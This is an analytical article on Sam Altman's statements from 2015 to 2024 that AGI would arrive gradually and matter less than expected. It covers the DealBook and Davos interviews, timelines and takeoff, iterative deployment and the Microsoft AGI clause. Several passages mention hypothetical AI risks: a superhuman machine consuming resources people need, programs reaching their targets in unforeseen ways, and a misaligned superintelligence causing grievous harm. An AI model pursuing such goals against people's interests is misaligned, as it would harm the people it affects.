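# Sam Altman's statements before December 2024 that AGI would change the world less than expected

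## What Altman said in December 2024, and what had been expected of AGI

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone. AGI means, roughly, AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks. For years Altman and others in the field had said AGI would reshape society and might endanger it. But by the end of 2024 Altman was saying that AGI would come early and the world would largely carry on. The best-known version of this claim dates from December 2024, though he had said parts of it before.

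On 4 December 2024, the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin interviewed Altman at the DealBook Summit, a yearly New York Times conference. The newspaper published the recording as *Sam Altman on the Future of A.I. and Society* (2024). Heath's *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*, a report for The Verge from the same day, quotes Altman's guess that "we will hit AGI sooner than most people in the world think" and that "it will matter much less". Altman said that "a lot of the safety concerns" that OpenAI and others had raised "actually don't come at the AGI moment". He said that once somebody has built AGI, "the world mostly goes on in mostly the same way, things grow faster", and that there is then "a long continuation from what we call AGI to what we call superintelligence", by which he means AI far more capable than any human.

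Altman also said that economic disruption would take a little longer than people think, because there is "a lot of inertia in society". "In the first couple of years, maybe not that much changes," he said, and after that "maybe a lot changes".

### The wording, and the word "whoosh"

Press versions of Altman's words differ. The Times's printed excerpt can't settle the exact wording because its editors condensed it, as the notice in Telecom Live's *Sam Altman downplays the dangers of AI* shows. Beebom's *Sam Altman Downplays AGI Risks; Now Warns About Superintelligence* has a slightly fuller transcription than Heath's, with "The economy moves faster" just before "things grow faster", but the meaning is the same.

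Windows Central's *The safety concerns expressed actually don't come at the AGI moment* reports Altman as predicting that AGI will arrive early and that "it won't matter much less", which, read literally, reverses the prediction. This is almost certainly a slip, because Heath and Beebom both contradict it and, according to the summary at the top of the same article, AGI will make "surprisingly little" difference to society.

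The same article includes the sentences leading up to the prediction, which Heath left out. Altman said that OpenAI meant to treat AGI as a marker along the way (the article prints "mile-maker") and had "left ourselves some flexibility because we don't know what will happen". In Video Highlight's *The Next Frontier*, a machine-made summary of the video, AGI comes up directly after OpenAI's relations with Microsoft, together with the question of how AGI would affect the two companies' deal. That deal excluded any technology judged to be AGI from Microsoft's licence. So the remark probably began as an answer to a question about the contract, and the "flexibility" was at least partly about when to declare AGI.

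The phrase "whoosh by", now often quoted alongside the claim, comes from a podcast interview of November 2024, and Altman does not seem to have repeated it at DealBook. It is in none of the three press transcriptions, nor in Video Highlight's summary, although a summary could easily drop one word. Windows Central's article on the DealBook interview introduces it as something Altman had said previously. The two statements are easy to confuse because they were made a month apart and make much the same point. A later Windows Central article, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AGI might have already whooshed by*, dates the prediction only to 2024.

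### Four claims in one

Altman made four claims at DealBook, and they can be true or false separately:

- AGI comes soon.
- Little changes when it does.
- A long stretch leads from AGI to superintelligence.
- Many of the safety concerns belong to that later stretch.

The claim that AGI will come soon is about its timeline, the field's term for the time left until AGI arrives. Altman gave no year in the transcribed remark, but Heath notes that he had recently hinted at 2025 and had said that existing hardware would be enough.

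Altman's claim that a long stretch would separate AGI from superintelligence is about the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A takeoff is slow if it takes years and fast if it takes days or months. Its speed is independent of the timeline, which is how long it takes to reach AGI. For example, AGI could be thirty years away and superintelligence could follow within a week. At DealBook, Altman combined a short timeline with a slow takeoff.

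In September 2024, Altman wrote on his own site that superintelligence was possible "in a few thousand days", as Morris (2024) reported for Fortune in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*. If "a few thousand" means two to four thousand, that is five and a half to eleven years, or roughly 2030 to 2035. Had AGI arrived in 2025, the "long continuation" from AGI to superintelligence would have lasted about five to ten years. That is longer than the takeoff of days that some people feared, but it is a short time for a parliament or a school system.

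The claim that little changes at first is the odd one, though how odd depends on the definition of AGI. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The New York Times introduced the DealBook recording with a broader definition, a machine that can do anything the human brain can do. Two months after the interview, in a post called *Three Observations*, Altman called AGI "a weakly defined term" and used it to mean a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields.

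Under the charter's wording, AGI would outperform people at most of the work they are paid for, so it is strange to say that the world would mostly go on as before. That could still be true for a while, because firms would have to buy the systems and reorganise around them, regulators would have to approve some of the uses, and customers would have to trust the results. This is presumably what Altman meant by inertia. The claim is much easier to believe under the looser wording of 2025, because a system at human level in many fields could still fail at enough things to need a person working alongside it. AGI could therefore "matter much less" either because society changes slowly, which was the reason Altman gave, or because the bar for AGI is low.

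Inertia is a decent argument that AGI's effects will be delayed, but it does not show that they will eventually be small. Altman did not say they would be; his "maybe a lot changes" comes right after his "maybe not that much changes". Inertia also gives little support to the idea of a slow takeoff. Hospitals and law firms may take years to adopt a new system, but an AI company can use its own models for AI research as soon as they are good enough, and it has a strong incentive to do so. If AGI speeds up that research, superintelligence could arrive while the rest of the economy is still adopting AGI. Altman does not address this in the transcribed remarks, but he has since partly conceded the point. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"* reports an interview in which he said that AI in use inside OpenAI was speeding up development, and that he now expected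 "a faster takeoff than I originally thought".

The safety claim depends on a slow takeoff. Worries about AI that outwits everyone do belong to superintelligence, but people can postpone them only if superintelligence is some way off. If the takeoff lasts a few months, AGI and the danger arrive at practically the same time. Other worries, such as people using AI to do harm, do not require superintelligence, and Altman's phrase "a lot of" allows for them.

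### The charge of lowering the bar

Reporters covered the same interview in opposite ways. Heath accused Altman of lowering the bar for AGI, saying that OpenAI's leaders now used "superintelligence" for what they used to call AGI, and that this was convenient given the company's terms with Microsoft. Heath's outlet, The Verge, described an "about-face" on its podcast page, *AGI is coming and nobody cares* (2024). Variety's *OpenAI CEO Altman* (2024), by contrast, described superintelligence in its headline as "more intense than people think", and Deadline's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Warns Of Rapid Disruption From “Superintelligence”, Talks Elon Musk* (2024) likewise emphasized that the economic impact would be slower but more intense than anticipated.

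Heath writes that OpenAI's charter once said AGI would "automate the great majority of intellectual labor", and Quartz later repeated this, but the charter as OpenAI publishes it has no such phrase. The error weakens Heath's evidence but does not refute the charge, because the charter's actual definition is about as demanding. Heath also had more specific evidence. The Verge had heard that OpenAI intended to combine its large language models and declare the result to be AGI. If so, OpenAI would be applying the label to something it could assemble from what it already had, and a modest effect would not be surprising.

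### What Altman had led people to expect

Altman's "much less" is a comparison with what most people expected. He was one of the sources of those expectations, as he partly acknowledged when he spoke of safety concerns "that we and others expressed".

Altman's starkest early text is *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015), a post on his personal site. The LessWrong repost *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence* points out that it predates OpenAI. Altman called the development of superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He wrote that such a machine might, without malice, use up resources that people need while pursuing some goal of its own, much as people wash their hands without any ill will towards bacteria. He added that he had learned as a student in Stanford's AI lab that programs often reach the targets set for them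 in ways nobody predicted.

Altman found it hard to hold a strong view on whether such a machine was ten years away or a hundred. He described a possible fast takeoff, in which progress might look slow "and then all of a sudden go vertical", because software that improves itself would improve at an exponential rate. He added in a parenthesis that progress might be more gradual and that "we may barely perceive it happening", which is close to what he would say nine years later.

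Two other points in Altman's 2015 post bear on the charge that he reversed his position. First, the post warned of danger from *superhuman* intelligence and recommended *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, quoted in The Independent's *What is superintelligence?*, covers any intellect that far outdoes human thinking "in virtually all domains of interest". So when Altman said in 2024 that many of the dangers belong to superintelligence, he was placing them roughly where he had in 2015, although the earlier post doesn't describe a separate stage called AGI followed by a long and fairly calm interval. Second, Altman complained in 2015 of a "bad habit of changing the definition of machine intelligence" whenever a program gets good at something, so that the achievement no longer counts. Heath accused him of doing the opposite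 by changing the definition to make an achievement count sooner.

In December 2017 Altman returned to the gradual version, previously a parenthesis, in *The Merge*, an essay about humans and machines growing together. He suggested that people had stopped saying "singularity" partly because the word implies a single moment, whereas the change now looked like a gradual process, "and gradual processes are hard to notice". He thought the merge had already begun, with phones and social media feeds steering what people do and feel. He also wrote that it would probably happen "sooner than most people think", almost the phrase he would use at DealBook. The rest of the essay is more dramatic. Altman expected humans to become the first species to design its own descendants, and thought that without a successful merge they might fade into a side branch of evolution.

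OpenAI's charter, from the following year, is partly consistent with the DealBook statement. It contains the expectation that AI will have "broad societal impact before AGI", and if much of the change comes beforehand, the arrival of AGI itself may stand out less. The passage on safety fits poorly with Altman's 2024 remark about where the concerns belong, because it places a serious danger in the run-up to AGI. In that passage, OpenAI worries about late-stage AGI development becoming "a competitive race without time for adequate safety ...", and promises to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-minded project that comes close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

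Altman's March 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything* is his fullest statement of what he expected for the economy. He wrote of a socioeconomic change "coming sooner than most people believe". He expected software that can think and learn to do more and more of the work that people now do, and power to shift further from labour to capital. Unless public policy adapted, he wrote, "most people will end up worse off than they are today". He proposed taxing companies and land, which he expected to make up most of the value in such a world, and distributing the proceeds.

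The 2021 essay also gives a schedule, which Clark (2023) copied into a mailing-list post, *Moore's law for Everything*. Within five years, computer programs would read legal documents and give medical advice. Within ten, they would do assembly-line work and perhaps become companions. In the decades after that, they would do almost everything, including making new scientific discoveries, and a "recursive loop of innovation" would speed up progress as smart machines helped make smarter ones. Altman did not mark any point on this schedule as the arrival of AGI, so it gave readers no particular moment at which to expect the change. He spread the change over decades, as he would in his later statements, but he expected it to be large from early on, and urgent enough that he wanted a new tax system to deal with it.

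## The 2023 statements: a gradual arrival with very large effects

In January 2023, Altman explained that he did not name a moment when AGI arrives because he thought there might not be a clear one. He was speaking to Connie Loizos of StrictlyVC, a venture capital newsletter, about six weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The interview probably took place on 12 or 13 January, since the newsletter's note on the video, reproduced in the Lifeboat Foundation's *StrictlyVC in conversation with Sam Altman, part two (OpenAI)* (2023), places it late in the week before 18 January.

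Loizos asked how far away AGI was. Altman replied, according to the machine transcript of StrictlyVC's *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview* (2023), that he found this harder to answer the closer AGI came, because its arrival would be "much blurrier" and "much more of a gradual transition" than people think. He also expected people to have "hugely different opinions" about when to declare victory. Part of that disagreement would come from what people want AGI to do. Someone who wants it to do office work will date its arrival differently from someone who wants it to make scientific discoveries, even if both watch the same system appear.

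### The two-by-two table

Altman then described a two-by-two table in which the timeline to AGI is short or long and the takeoff after it is slow or fast. He said he thought we were heading for a short timeline with a slow takeoff, and that this was the safest combination and the one he most hoped for.

He put example numbers on the table in March 2023, when he spoke to the podcaster Lex Fridman in the week of GPT-4's release. In The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, the takeoff begins either the next year or in twenty years, and it lasts either one year or ten. Adding the two figures gives the time until the takeoff is over:

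| | Slow takeoff (ten years) | Fast takeoff (one year) |
|---|---|---|
| **Short timeline (AGI next year)** | 11 years | 2 years |
| **Long timeline (AGI in twenty years)** | 30 years | 21 years |

Both cells in the bottom row leave more time to prepare, so it isn't obvious why the top left cell should be the safest. Altman gave his reasons in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay OpenAI published on 24 February 2023. He wrote that a slow takeoff gives people more time to learn from experience how to make the systems safe, and to adapt to them. This is a reason to prefer the left-hand column, but it doesn't favour either row.

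The first of two arguments for the top row is that shorter timelines seem "more amenable to coordination". The essay doesn't explain why, but it notes in a footnote that AGI will apparently need huge amounts of computing power, so the world will know who is working on it. Presumably a handful of visible companies can agree on precautions more easily than the larger number that could afford the work once chips are cheaper.

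The other part is what the essay calls a "compute overhang". If researchers work out how to build AGI only after fast, cheap chips are plentiful, they could run many copies of the first AGI, or train a much larger successor, almost at once. If they work it out early, while chips are scarce, each further step has to wait for new hardware. On this argument, a short timeline makes a slow takeoff more likely. Altman told Fridman that a slow takeoff is harder to get with longer timelines, and added that he was "very afraid of the fast takeoffs".

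Neither part of the argument is very secure. A commenter on *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*, a copy of the essay on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, called the argument for short timelines the biggest crux. The commenter was willing to believe that short timelines could help coordination, but only if developers were seriously trying to coordinate. Because of the profit motive, the commenter suspected that Altman had chosen the policy first and found the argument afterwards. ChatGPT had brought timelines forward and, in the commenter's view, had also sped up the race between companies. This is a strong objection, because a release that speeds up rivals uses up the advantage that the early date was supposed to provide. The overhang argument has a similar weakness, because it assumes that chips stay scarce, and a company that buys as many as it can makes that less likely.

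### The best case and the worst case

A member of the StrictlyVC audience asked Altman for the best and worst outcomes. He said the best was so good that he found it hard to imagine. He could picture "unbelievable abundance" and AI systems helping to discover more in one year than humanity had in 70,000. The worst was "lights out for all of us", a phrase that appeared in the headline of a Fortune report, Bove (2023), *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT, says the A.I. future is both...*. In the short term, Altman was more worried about accidental misuse of a very powerful system than about an AI that "wakes up and decides to be evil". He said it was impossible to overstate the importance of safety work.

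Altman also said in the interview that people were "begging to be disappointed" and would be. He was talking about GPT-4, OpenAI's next model, which had been the subject of rumours for six months. The public seemed to expect "an actual AGI", and OpenAI didn't have one. The remark sounds like an early version of the DealBook statement, but Altman expected disappointment because GPT-4 would fall short of AGI. He wasn't predicting how much AGI itself would matter.

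Altman therefore said in one interview both that AGI would arrive gradually and that its effects could be enormous. These claims are compatible. Suppose an economy grows by 2% in the first year, and its growth rate then rises by two percentage points every year until it reaches 20% in the tenth. After ten years, output would be about 2.8 times its starting level, compared with about 1.2 times at a steady 2%.

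Growth never jumps in this example. After two years the accelerating economy is only about 2% larger than the steady one, and someone living in it could fairly say that not much had changed. By the end of the tenth year it is 2.3 times as large as the steady one, and at its new rate it would double in under four years. So the gradual arrival of AGI wouldn't imply that its effects will be small. In January 2023 Altman used the size of the effects as a reason for going slowly: given "the magnitude of the economic impact we expect", he said, "more gradual is better". He didn't offer a separate argument that the effects would be small.

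### Gradual arrival as a policy

Altman had mostly described a gradual transition to Loizos as something that would happen, but *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that OpenAI should try to bring it about, because "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one". OpenAI would do this through a policy usually called iterative deployment, which means releasing a system while it is still fairly weak. People learn what it does well and badly by using it, institutions and lawmakers respond, and OpenAI corrects what it can before releasing a stronger one. The essay argues that this works better than planning without such experience, since most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. Altman told Fridman that the aim was to make mistakes "while the stakes are low".

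Altman's favourite example came from schools. In a November 2023 interview with The New York Times, *I Think We're Heading Toward the Best World Ever*, he recalled that school districts rushed to ban ChatGPT within days of its release. Soon afterwards, he said, districts and teachers decided the bans were a mistake and began to encourage its use. He thought this change of mind could not have happened if ChatGPT had not been released. It is a fair example of society learning from a product, though Altman was not a neutral judge of how well it had gone.

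ChatGPT is also an awkward case for the policy, because a company can improve its models in small steps and still shock most people if they notice only one of the steps. Altman told Loizos that developers had had access to the underlying model for about ten months before ChatGPT came out, so the step to ChatGPT "should have been predictable". The public was astonished anyway, and he admitted he had been "miscalibrated" about that. In November he said he wished OpenAI had released something in between.

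Under the policy, OpenAI would "significantly change" its plans if releasing systems came to do more harm than good, for instance by empowering malicious actors or speeding up an unsafe race. The essay gives no threshold for this.

Altman's essay describes large potential effects from AGI, which it defines as systems "generally smarter than humans." He expected powerful AI to make the world progress much faster, and wrote that AGI could increase abundance and give everyone help with almost any cognitive task. The risks of AGI he listed included misuse, "drastic accidents" and disruption of society, and he wrote that OpenAI would operate as if the risks were existential.

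The essay calls the first AGI "just a point along the continuum of intelligence" and says that if progress continues from there, the world could become "extremely different from how it is today". A misaligned superintelligence, meaning one whose goals conflict with what people want, "could cause grievous harm to the world", and so could an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence. The essay already contains much of the view Altman gave at DealBook, with AGI as one point on a continuum and the gravest dangers coming later. But it doesn't promise a calm period in between, because an AGI able to speed up its own development could cause major changes "surprisingly quickly", and even a transition that starts slowly would probably go "pretty quickly in the final stages".

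In his conversation with Fridman the next month, Altman said someone had told him over the weekend that OpenAI had shipped an AGI, and that the person was going about their daily life and wasn't that impressed. Altman said GPT-4 was obviously not an AGI, but "I get the point and the world is continuing on." He would say something close to this about AGI itself at DealBook. But he also told Fridman that his current worries were disinformation and economic shocks "far beyond anything we're prepared for", and that neither required superintelligence. This fits badly with his later remark that many of the safety concerns don't come at the AGI moment.

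### Autumn 2023

In the autumn Altman said that a decade earlier "a lot of people" would have taken GPT-4 or GPT-5 for AGI, but that they now thought of such a system as a "nice little chatbot". The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says ChatGPT would have passed for an AGI* reports the remark without naming the event, and its picture is credited to the Technical University of Munich. The event was almost certainly the Wall Street Journal's Tech Live conference. The article says Altman spoke alongside Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and gives her definition of AGI as a system that can generalise across many areas of human work. The Indian Express' *Sam Altman dispels fears about AGI* (2023) quotes nearly the same definition from the Journal's interview. *How Sam Altman got it wrong on a key part of AI* (Jones, 2023) says that interview took place in Laguna Beach, California,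 on a Tuesday, which was 17 October 2023.

The remark is about how quickly people get used to AI. Altman approved of the moving goalposts because "it makes us work harder", although in 2015 he had called this a bad habit. He had told Fridman in March that GPT-4 was "definitely not an AGI", so the remark doesn't mean that AGI had come and gone without much effect.

The rest of the reporting on the event points to large effects. Altman named AGI and cheap, abundant energy as the two things that would do most to improve the human condition over the coming decades. OODA Loop's *3 Ways Tomorrow's AI Will Differ From Today's Chatbots* (2023) reprints part of a column by Joanna Stern, the Journal's interviewer. By Stern's account, Altman said that AI would change work faster than earlier technological revolutions had, perhaps so much that today's workers would not recognise the jobs. He told the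 audience that he wasn't afraid of jobs changing, because about half of them change or disappear every century or so, but that society had to confront "the speed at which this is going to happen".

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Executives Say AI Will Be Able to Do Any Job Within 10 Years* makes an even stronger claim, but its headline may overstate what Altman said. According to The Decoder, he said only that people would need to agree on a definition of AGI within a decade, and that human experts would still outperform machines in their own fields.

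The exception came four weeks later, on 15 November 2023, when Altman recorded an interview with Kevin Roose and Casey Newton for Hard Fork, the New York Times technology podcast. This was two days before OpenAI's board briefly removed him. Newton asked whether he ever felt "A.I. vertigo", the dizziness of thinking about what AI might do to one's job and to society. Altman said he had, especially around the launch of GPT-3, but that "you do get your legs under you". He went on, "I think the future will somehow be less different than we think", and then, "Like, we invent AGI, and it matters less than we think."

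The claim predates the Davos remarks by two months. In the edited transcript printed by The New York Times, the sentence after the claim, "And yet it's what I expect to happen", reads as if something before it is missing, but the meaning is clear enough. When Roose asked why, Altman said that there is "a lot of inertia in society", a phrase he repeated at DealBook a year later, and that people are "remarkably adaptable to any amount of change".

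Inertia implies that less will change, at least for a while, whereas adaptability implies that people will cope even if a great deal changes. Altman had given Fridman chess as an example of adaptability, saying it had never been more popular, decades after a computer beat the world champion. But people watch chess for the players, while a client who needs a contract checked mostly wants it checked correctly and may not care who or what does it.

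A low bar for AGI does not easily explain the November remark. Earlier in the interview, Altman had called AGI "a ridiculous and meaningless term", and Roose had proposed defining it as a computer that can do any cognitive task a human can. Altman asked whether an AI that couldn't discover new physics would count, and said he wouldn't call that "done with the mission". He said a system would need to come up with new ideas and test them before "we want to call it AGI". He may have had a lower bar in mind when he answered Newton, but nothing he said suggests it.

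The things Altman expected to stay the same were mostly social. He said that after AGI there would still be governments, and people would still be busy and squabble. He also expected great material abundance, a quality of life that we "probably just can't imagine now", and computers that could do "unbelievably different" things for their users. He still thought future systems might be capable of significant harm.

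Three weeks later, in a podcast that the comedian Trevor Noah released on 7 December, Altman again predicted large effects. The Los Angeles Times' *Sam Altman tells Trevor Noah what he really thinks about his ouster* quotes him as saying that AI would be "a force for economic justice in the world". He also expected things to "go really wrong with AI", and said that the existential risks were the ones people had to prevent. In the newspaper's account, he does not repeat the claim that AGI would matter less than people think.

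## The Davos remarks of January 2024

Altman repeated the claim to a much larger audience at Davos, the Swiss resort where the World Economic Forum holds its annual meeting. On Tuesday 16 January 2024, he and Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, spoke to the journalist Brad Stone at Bloomberg House. Bloomberg's recording is titled *OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anna Makanju Talk AI Expansion, US Politics*. Altman said that AGI could come in the "reasonably close-ish future", but that it "will change the world much less than we all think", and he said the same about jobs.

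CNBC's report of the interview, which Noire TV Network's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says Human-Level AI Is Coming* reproduces, omits the question that led to the remark but explains that "it" meant AGI. The report begins by saying that Altman thinks concerns about AI dramatically reshaping the world are "overblown", which is CNBC's word. Altman compared the change with what people expect, and a change much smaller than expected can still be large.

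The day after Trump won the Iowa caucus, Altman was also asked whether AI might worsen inequality and displace the working class. "Yes, for sure," he said, "I think that's something to think about." But he later added, "This is much more of a tool than I expected." Ivison's *Different views* quotes the next sentence: "It'll get better, but it's not yet replacing jobs." These last two remarks are about the AI of January 2024. They are poor evidence about AGI, because a tool needs somebody to use it, and AGI as the charter defines it would be "highly autonomous".

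### Demand, and the 10,000 virtual employees

The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-4 is just a preview* notes that Altman expected smaller effects than he had previously assumed. It also quotes a reason he gave at Davos: "There will be no lack of demand, people will just do more."

Whether that saves jobs depends on how much of the work AI takes over. If AI does half the hours of work that a product needs, customers have to buy twice as much for people to work as many hours as before. At 90%, customers have to buy ten times as much, and at 99%, a hundred times. Demand for software might well grow tenfold if software became cheap, but demand for tax returns won't. If AI can do all of the work, no increase in demand is enough to save the jobs.

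In the second half of the Bloomberg interview, Altman described a future in which AI does nearly all work. Disconnect, a blog critical of the technology industry, quotes him imagining that thinking would become cheaper "by a factor of a thousand or a million", and that anyone could run a company of "10,000 great virtual employees" who never sleep. "This is going to happen," he said. At those rates, an hour of expert work that now costs $100 would cost between ten cents and a hundredth of a cent. It is hard to see how that world would be only slightly different from this one. Altman may have been thinking of a stage well after the first AGI, as he explicitly was at DealBook, but he doesn't distinguish between the two in the words Disconnect quotes.

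### The two-week freak-out

On Wednesday 17 January (The Economist, 2024), Altman appeared with Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, which was OpenAI's biggest investor. Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist, interviewed them.

Reports of this conversation differ on whether Altman was talking about GPT-4 or AGI when he described a two-week freak-out. In Ivison's account, he was describing the reaction to GPT-4, which "did not change the world". In The Economist's *The Sam and Satya show*, he says the first AGI will bring "a two-week freakout", after which "people will go on with their lives". VentureBeat also reports that he was talking about AGI.

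Altman first joked that GPT-4 had frightened people who were now asking "Why is it so slow?", and then predicted that AGI would get the same reception. *AI Horizons* (2024), a short summary of the conversation, quotes an early remark about the freak-out over GPT-4 and a later one about people going on with their lives after AGI. Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says there's no 'big red button'* has the two in the same order, although it confuses AGI with superintelligence.

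GPT-4 is weak evidence for that prediction. People calmed down about it partly because they used it and found out what it couldn't do. Altman said on Thursday's panel that current systems had an "extremely limited" capability. A system that outperformed people at most paid work would give them no such reason. The alarm of 2023 also lasted longer than two weeks. GPT-4 came out in March, and that autumn the British government held an international summit on AI safety and President Biden issued an executive order on AI.

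Altman also argued that progress is "surprisingly continuous". According to The Economist, he compared it to the iPhone, where no single model was a big leap but the difference between the first and the latest is extraordinary. This is a good reason to expect any fuss over AGI to be short, since the first system that counts as AGI may be only a little better than the one before it. But gradual progress can still have large effects, as smartphones showed by changing how people shop, travel and meet over fifteen years.

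Altman was less certain than the headlines suggested. Quartz quotes him saying that "we always find new things to do", but also that it seemed "somewhat different" if AI has more cognitive power than any human. In Ivison's report, he dismissed "contemporaneous accounts of tech revolutions" as "always wrong". Ivison sets this remark against an International Monetary Fund warning that AI could harm 40% of the world's jobs, but the remark would count equally against a forecast that little will change.

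On the same Wednesday, Altman told a reporter that AI would "vastly accelerate the rate of scientific discovery". He added that he didn't expect this in 2024, "but when it happens, it's a big, big deal" (Axios, *Altman says ChatGPT will have to evolve in “uncomfortable” ways*).

### The reasons he gave on the panel

Altman defended the claim at greatest length on 18 January, in a session titled "Technology in a Turbulent World" (World Economic Forum, *Davos 2024*). CNN host Fareed Zakaria asked him what would be left for people to do if AI could out-analyse and out-calculate them, and perhaps be better at empathy too.

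Altman answered that people care about other people. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he returned to chess, the example he had given Fridman. When IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, he said, commentators announced the end of the game, yet people still play and watch it, and "almost no one, watches two AIs play each other". He added that when he finishes a book he loves, he wants to know all about the author's life.

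This is true, and it probably protects work in which the person is part of what the customer is paying for, such as sport, live music and some kinds of care. But chess also shows that this protection is narrow. Grandmasters now prepare with machines, which have taken over finding the best move. The contest survived, but it supports only a small number of full-time players.

Earlier in the session, when Zakaria asked about trust, Altman said that people are "pretty forgiving of other humans making mistakes", but not of computers. He guessed that self-driving cars would have to be between 10 and 100 times safer than human drivers before people accepted them, "maybe even more". *ChatGPT’s creator Sam Altman was asked what humans would still do better* (Hetzner, 2024) presents this as his reason for thinking that people will go on making the decisions, but Altman doesn't connect the two in the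 transcript.

The double standard would delay AI's effects, though perhaps not for long. If a system starts out as safe as a human driver and its accident rate halves every year, it will be ten times safer in just over three years and a hundred times safer in under seven. The standard is also strict mainly where lives are at stake. Altman said people don't much mind errors from a tool they know to be unreliable, and that the hardest case is a system that is right 99.99% of the time, because "you let your guard down". A clerk who checks 200 answers a day from such a system would find, on average, one mistake every fifty working days. Most clerks would stop checking long before that, so people may well trust AI too early for ordinary paperwork.

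Altman's remaining reason was that work would move to "a little bit higher of a level of abstraction". He said he was "certainly not a great AI researcher" and that his role was to work out what OpenAI should do and coordinate the people doing it. He said everyone's job would become a bit more like that.

Julie Sweet, chief executive of the consulting firm Accenture, gave the panel an example that supports Altman. Accenture used to have thousands of people testing computer systems by hand, and that work "essentially went away in 2015". Yet the firm grew from 500,000 employees in 2019 to 740,000. But Accenture's employees could move to tasks that the testing software couldn't do, whereas Zakaria had asked about AI that is better than people at analysis generally, and deciding what to do next is largely analysis. Organisations also need far fewer people to set direction than to do the work,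 so giving everyone a coordinator's job would require an enormous number of new projects.

Hetzner thought nobody on the panel had a convincing answer to Zakaria, and Altman came close to agreeing. "I admit it does feel different this time," he said, because general-purpose cognition is so close to what people treasure about being human. He also said that AI would have "massive effects on the world" and "could go very wrong", and that the methods for aligning AI with human values would not work for much more powerful systems without new inventions. He expected more stress and "more strange things" as the world got closer to AGI. These remarks suggest more disruption than a two-week freak-out.

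### The interview with Bill Gates

A few days before Davos, Bill Gates released a podcast interview in which Altman made a prediction that sounds like the opposite of his Davos remarks. When Gates remarked that AI, unlike earlier technologies, could improve very rapidly, Altman answered that this was "the scary part", according to MSPoweruser's *We're advancing way too fast with AI*. The Decoder reports that he went on to say that each technological revolution had been faster than the last, and that "this will be the fastest by far". He found the speed at which society and the labour market would have to adapt "potentially a little scary".

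Altman did not change his mind within a week, because he already held both views in autumn 2023. Slashdot's *Bill Gates Interviews Sam Altman, Who Predicts Fastest Tech Revolution 'By Far'* notes that he and Gates recorded their conversation long before its release, and before the board removed Altman in November 2023, except for an exchange about OpenAI's boardroom crisis. Two days before his removal, Altman also told Hard Fork that AGI would matter less than people think.

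Altman's Davos remarks and his interview with Gates fit together only loosely. His main reason for expecting less change was inertia, and a society with that much inertia would not go through the fastest technological revolution in history, although a fast revolution can still disappoint people who expected even more. The interview does help explain his point about abstraction, but the explanation is an argument for larger effects. He told Gates that a programmer who becomes three times more effective not only writes three times as much but can "think of totally different things", as happened when programmers moved on from punch cards.

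### A softened tone

VentureBeat described Altman's tone at Davos as "noticeably softened" and "far less prophetic", and pointed out that OpenAI had just replaced a board preoccupied with the dangers of AGI. The board crisis may have encouraged him to make the claim more often, but it can't have been the origin, because he had already made the claim on Hard Fork before the crisis.

Others looked to regulation for an explanation, but they disagreed about whether the pressure on Altman had grown or eased. Both accounts fit his remark equally well, so neither explains much. CNBC's round-up of the week, published by CNBC Africa, dates his change in tone on AI's dangers to when governments began looking for ways to rein in technology companies. Disconnect argued that he could drop the "scaremongering" because regulation had become less of a threat.

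In *Sam Altman Says Human-Tier AI Is Coming Soon*, a report for the technology site Futurism, Tangermann objected that the claim was easy for Altman to make, since his wealth could protect him if AI made people obsolete. Tangermann also noted that others at Davos were predicting dramatic job losses that same year. Altman's wealth has no bearing on whether he was right, but it is relevant to the phrase "people will go on with their lives", which could be true of most people while a minority lose their livelihoods.

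### The AGI clause

Minton Beddoes made the most specific challenge after Altman told her that he didn't think "anybody agrees anymore what AGI means". She replied that the meaning mattered to OpenAI and Microsoft. Microsoft's licence excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached it. If the board decided it had, she suggested, the commercial relationship would be "kind of out the window".

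Altman played this down. According to VentureBeat, he said there would be "a moment to reconsider", that the board would "need a time to sit down", and that he hoped OpenAI would keep selling its products. When Minton Beddoes asked whether a future board might surprise them, he joked that he had learned that lesson early, "when the stakes are relatively low". He didn't say how the board would recognise AGI.

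OpenAI's contract with Microsoft apparently already contained a test for AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the arrangement to Microsoft's first investment in July 2019. He quotes a December 2024 report by The Information about an undisclosed agreement the companies made in 2023. Under that agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

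This weakens the suspicion that Altman was playing down AGI because of the contract. At Davos, with Nadella beside him, talk of a vague and undramatic AGI would have reassured Microsoft. After DealBook, Heath suspected that a low bar would help OpenAI get away from Microsoft. But if the reported test was the one that applied, OpenAI could not have ended the licence by calling a modest system AGI. A system that can earn $100 billion is also unlikely to leave the world almost unchanged.

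The companies have since dropped the clause. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and on 27 April 2026 they replaced the arrangement. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence through 2032, and according to OpenAI's *NEXT PHASE OF MICROSOFT PARTNERSHIP*, the company's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took that phrase to mean that the clause no longer applied, and The Decoder also reported its removal. Since then, nothing Altman said about AGI could have released OpenAI from Microsoft's licence.

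### Jobs since Davos

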